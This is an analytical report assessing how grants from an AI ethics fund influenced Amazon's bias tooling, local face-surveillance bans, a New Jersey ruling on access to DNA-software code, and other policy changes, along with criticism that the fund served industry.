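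These counts mostly record what grantees said about themselves. The evaluators sometimes treat these claims as established. They report that a quarter of grantees linked changes to their work, then in the next sentence describe the same grantees as "catalyzing change". The evidence for some of these links is weak. The Media Lab team behind Gobo thought a Facebook post about how the site selects content was a sign that the company was paying attention to the team's questions. Mozilla credited its fellows with contributing to Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising, but admitted that direct attribution was difficult.

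The counts may also miss some effects. Grantees told the evaluators that companies rarely say whose advice they have taken, and that confidentiality agreements or fear of damaging a relationship can keep grantees quiet. Meedan said that some of its partners had changed their policies because of its work and that its influence was "somewhat underreported". The University of Regina advised TikTok on an experiment and never learned the outcome.

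The totals could be too high or too low, so individual cases are more informative. Six follow, with the people or organisations that vouch for the grantee's part in each.

| Change | Grantee | Grant | Who supports the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure of bias in Amazon's software | Oxford Internet Institute | $365,000 | Amazon and the grantee |
| Local bans on government face surveillance in Massachusetts | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts | $500,000 | The grantee |
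| A New Jersey ruling on access to DNA software | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group | $235,000 | The grantee; the court summarised its joint brief |
| Impact assessments for automated decisions in Canada's government | AI Now | $662,000 | The grantee |
| AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Berkman Klein Center | Part of $8.3 million | The grantee |
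| A New York City law on police surveillance | EFF | The same $235,000 | The grantee |

### Amazon's bias tests

The best-documented effect on a company began with the legal paper *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell compared technical measures of fairness with European Union discrimination law. They found that European courts decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disparity matters, so no fixed formula can settle whether a system discriminates. But they thought judges and developers could at least start from the same statistical evidence, and proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity.

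The simpler version, demographic disparity, takes a group's share of the people a system rejects and subtracts its share of the people accepted. A positive result means that the group is overrepresented among the rejected. The conditional version calculates this figure separately within subgroups, such as applicants to the same department, and then averages the results, giving larger subgroups more weight:

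Conditional disparity = sum over subgroups of (people in subgroup ÷ all people) × (disparity in subgroup)

Suppose two university departments have 100 applicants each. The first has 80 men and 20 women and admits three-quarters of each group. The second has 20 men and 80 women and admits a quarter of each group. Women make up 65% of those rejected and 35% of those admitted, a disparity of 30 percentage points. Yet within each department, women's share of the rejected equals their share of the admitted, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most of the women applied to the department with the lower admission rate.

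Something similar happened in Berkeley admissions in the 1970s, according to Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on Amazon's software. The measure cannot show whether department is a fair basis for comparison, which is why the Oxford researchers wanted judges to keep making the final decision.

Das found the paper while reviewing research for the team building SageMaker Clarify, a product that helps developers detect bias in data and models and explain a model's predictions. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), a technical paper on the product, dates its launch to December 2020, nine months after the Oxford paper first appeared. Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability* credits the Oxford research with inspiring the measure. The article is partly publicity, and one of the three researchers, Chris Russell, had joined Amazon by then.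 Even so, a named employee's account of how the idea reached the product is much better evidence than a grantee's impression that a company was paying attention.

The effect was smaller than the evaluation suggests. Etulain and colleagues imply that the paper led to Clarify's bias tests in general, but Amazon credits it with only one measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2021) also describes this measure as part of a wider suite. The researchers acknowledged three funders besides the Miami Foundation. Neither Amazon nor Oxford reported how many customers used the measure, or whether any changed a system because of it. The evaluators also say that the bank HSBC adopted the research, but they cite only the paper itself for this.

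Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features for it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it. AWS advises others to calculate bias measures themselves with ordinary data software, and names several measures but not the Oxford one. Developers can still use the Oxford measure because its formula is public, but fewer will now find it ready-made.

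### Face surveillance in Massachusetts

The ACLU of Massachusetts ran a campaign called "Press Pause on Face Surveillance", aimed at government use of software that identifies people from images of their faces. The grant let it hire a policy lawyer, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, who worked on the public campaign and the local bans. The ACLU also requested public records, sued to obtain them, organised a week of action by students and testified for a state bill to suspend government use of the technology.

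Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, but they quote the ACLU as saying that the new lawyer helped it to "fight and win seven". They do not explain the difference. One ban may have come before the lawyer was appointed, in which case seven is the better figure for what the grant made possible. The Intercept independently reported one of the state's bans, in Somerville, in 2019.

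The evaluation overstates the result in places. Its summary refers to "the ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts", but the bans covered individual cities and towns. At state level, the evaluators credit the campaign with prompting the legislature to commission a study of whether to impose "even tighter rules" on government use, which implies that state law already set some limits. The evaluators also describe a "landmark civil rights case" that the ACLU won at the Boston City Council in October 2021, but this was a unanimous vote for an ordinance that put the city's surveillance technology under council oversight.

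The evaluation contains no official record crediting the ACLU with any of these votes, and other groups may have campaigned for them too. But the account is plausible because it names a person the grant paid for and describes work aimed directly at the councils that later acted. The bans are among the few changes that stopped a use of AI altogether. In 2022 the evaluators did not expect anyone to reverse the fund's legal reforms soon.

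### What the court decided in New Jersey v. Pickett

The court in this case ruled that a defendant could inspect the code of a program that linked him to a crime. The evaluators overstate the decision when they write that the case "ruled in favor of reversing the use of AI to imprison."

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Some of the DNA on the guns and a ski mask that police recovered did not meet the standards for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele program compares the probability that a suspect contributed to a sample with the probability that an unrelated person did. The program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and the mask.

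New Jersey's courts had never assessed TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted its methods. The defence asked for the program's source code to look for errors. Cybergenetics considered the code a trade secret and offered a supervised inspection, in which the defence's expert could take only handwritten notes and would face an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take one person about eight and a half years. In June 2020 the judge refused the defence's request.

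In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It held that defendants who show a particular need may examine the code of new DNA software of this kind under a protective order that keeps the code confidential. The court did not bar TrueAllele or find it unreliable. Pickett had not yet stood trial, and the case went back to the lower court.

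EFF and the ACLU of New Jersey filed a joint brief, one of six outside submissions in favour of access. The state's attorney general filed a seventh, opposing access. The judges called the submissions "extraordinarily thoughtful" and said that setting out the arguments informed their decision. But they gave the joint brief only a short summary and declined to rule on its additional argument that the kind of statistic TrueAllele produces undermines a fair trial.

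EFF was on the winning side, but the court might well have ruled the same way without its brief. Other influences are easier to see in the ruling. The judges considered themselves bound by the reasoning of an earlier New Jersey case in which a breathalyser manufacturer had to reveal its code. They also pointed to errors in two other DNA programs, STRmix and New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool. It is also hard to divide credit among the outside groups. *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021), from the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School, notes that the ruling also matches the position the clinic had taken on behalf of the non-profit Upturn.

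Forensic's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics, they argued that testing, rather than code inspection, had uncovered the faults in the other two programs. The maker of STRmix (2021) also complained that some of the outside briefs contained mistakes about its product. These objections weaken one of the court's reasons but do not affect the breathalyser precedent.

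The ruling may have helped other defendants. EFF reported that a federal court in Pennsylvania cited it in *US v. Ellis* and agreed with arguments in EFF's brief. According to the evaluators, EFF and the ACLU of Pennsylvania had argued that defendants have a right to challenge DNA software, and the court ordered the company to disclose its code to the defence.

### Impact assessments in Canada

AI Now used part of its grant to develop algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines the possible harms of an automated system. AI Now reported that the Canadian government, while drafting a rule on automated decisions, proposed requiring an assessment for every system. The evaluators compare the rule to an executive order because it binds federal departments and agencies. By 2022 the government featured the assessments on its web page about responsible AI use.

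The order of events is consistent with AI Now's account. Wachter and colleagues cite AI Now's framework, published in 2018, and a Canadian draft with the same name, which they consulted in March 2019, but they do not connect the two. The same footnote cites Alessandro Mantelero's 2018 proposal for assessing the effects of AI on human rights and society, so Canadian officials could have drawn on several sources. AI Now's influence is likely but unproven without a draft or memo crediting it from the Treasury Board, the body responsible for the rule. Such a document would make this one of the fund's strongest results.

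### Changes that many groups sought

The Berkman Klein Center advised an OECD expert group on AI. Etulain and colleagues say its guidance "resulted in" high-level principles that 42 countries adopted, but that claim is too strong. They cite the centre's interim report of January 2019, and the OECD did not adopt the principles until May. The report can show that the centre gave advice, but not what the countries finally accepted or why. Expert groups also take advice from many people, and the evaluators do not identify any passage that came from Berkman Klein. The principles are not legally binding.

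In New York, EFF claims only to have taken part in a campaign of several years for the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the city council passed in June 2020. The law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they intend to use, let the public comment, and then give a final version to the council and the mayor, but it does not ban any of the technologies.

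It is unclear how much the fund helped this campaign. EFF included the law in its final report on the grant, but the evaluators' summary of the grant mentions only research, court briefs and advice to public defenders. Some of the campaigning may also have preceded the grant. EFF probably deserves some of the credit for the law, and the fund probably deserves a smaller share.

The evaluators link the Data Care Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2018 and again in 2021, to Berkman Klein's work on "information fiduciaries", the idea that internet companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. But Balkin and Zittrain had already made the case for the idea in *The Atlantic* in 2016, before the grant, and the bill has not become law.

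### Did the fund serve the technology industry?

Rodrigo Ochigame, the former Media Lab researcher who wrote The Intercept's article, charged that much of the work on "ethical AI" suited the companies it was supposed to hold to account, even if it had a real effect. He included research that the fund supported.

Ochigame argued that governments can leave companies to follow voluntary principles for a new technology, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies prefer the first two options. Research on "fair" algorithms can help them, because it presents a harmful product as one that needs better data or testing. In 2019, for example, three Californian cities and Somerville banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias. According to Ochigame, companies promoting their own ethics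 programmes often cited research that Ito had supported, at least partly through the fund.

The Intercept also reported that two of the fund's grantees had taken corporate money. Microsoft provided Data & Society's initial funding, and AI Now received some of its money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. Ochigame accepted that some research in the field was "useful and nuanced", but thought that most of the well-funded work suited the industry's agenda.

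The Amazon case fits this argument fairly well, because the company added a fairness measure to a product, kept selling the product and received favourable publicity. But the Oxford researchers had argued for evidence that courts could use to enforce existing law, not for voluntary ethics. They warned that letting developers choose their own thresholds would shift power from judges to companies.

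Etulain and colleagues view the fund much more favourably, calling it a "counterweight" to the industry's resources and priorities. Zittrain and other leaders told them that this had been part of the plan. The evaluators' main evidence is how much companies spend on AI, which shows why a counterweight might be useful but not that the fund was one. They do not examine grantees' corporate funding or address Ochigame's charge.

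The grants themselves are better evidence. The ACLU campaign sought the kind of restriction Ochigame favoured, on a technology that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were all developing or selling. The article mentions Somerville's ban but not the fund's support for a campaign for more bans in the same state. EFF challenged a company's right to keep its code secret in criminal trials. These two grants came to $735,000, about 3% of the money awarded, so restrictions and litigation were a small part of the fund's work, though they produced some of its clearest results.

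Researchers at both anchor institutions wrote to the Massachusetts legislature, urging it to study the risks of pretrial risk scores more closely, and later reported that it had changed a bill in line with their advice. Ochigame's own group at the Media Lab opposed the scores altogether. In December 2018 its members urged Ito to leave the Partnership on AI, an industry-funded body that they thought was weakening their opposition. Ochigame argued that the lab could afford to leave because it had tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors.

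That argument counts against the strongest version of the charge, because Ochigame believed the fund's money gave the lab independence from the industry and blamed Ito for not using that independence. The lab stayed in the Partnership, but Access Now, another of the fund's grantees, resigned in 2020, saying the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes.

Ito did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The article continued to circulate among scholars, and Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted it in *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection on AI ethics.

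The clearest legal changes limited how police, prosecutors and government departments could use AI, while the changes inside companies were voluntary. A police department cannot set aside a city's ban on face surveillance, but Amazon stopped offering Clarify to new customers without needing anyone's permission. This difference is a stronger basis for criticizing the fund than the claim that the fund as a whole worked for the technology industry, which the evidence does not support.
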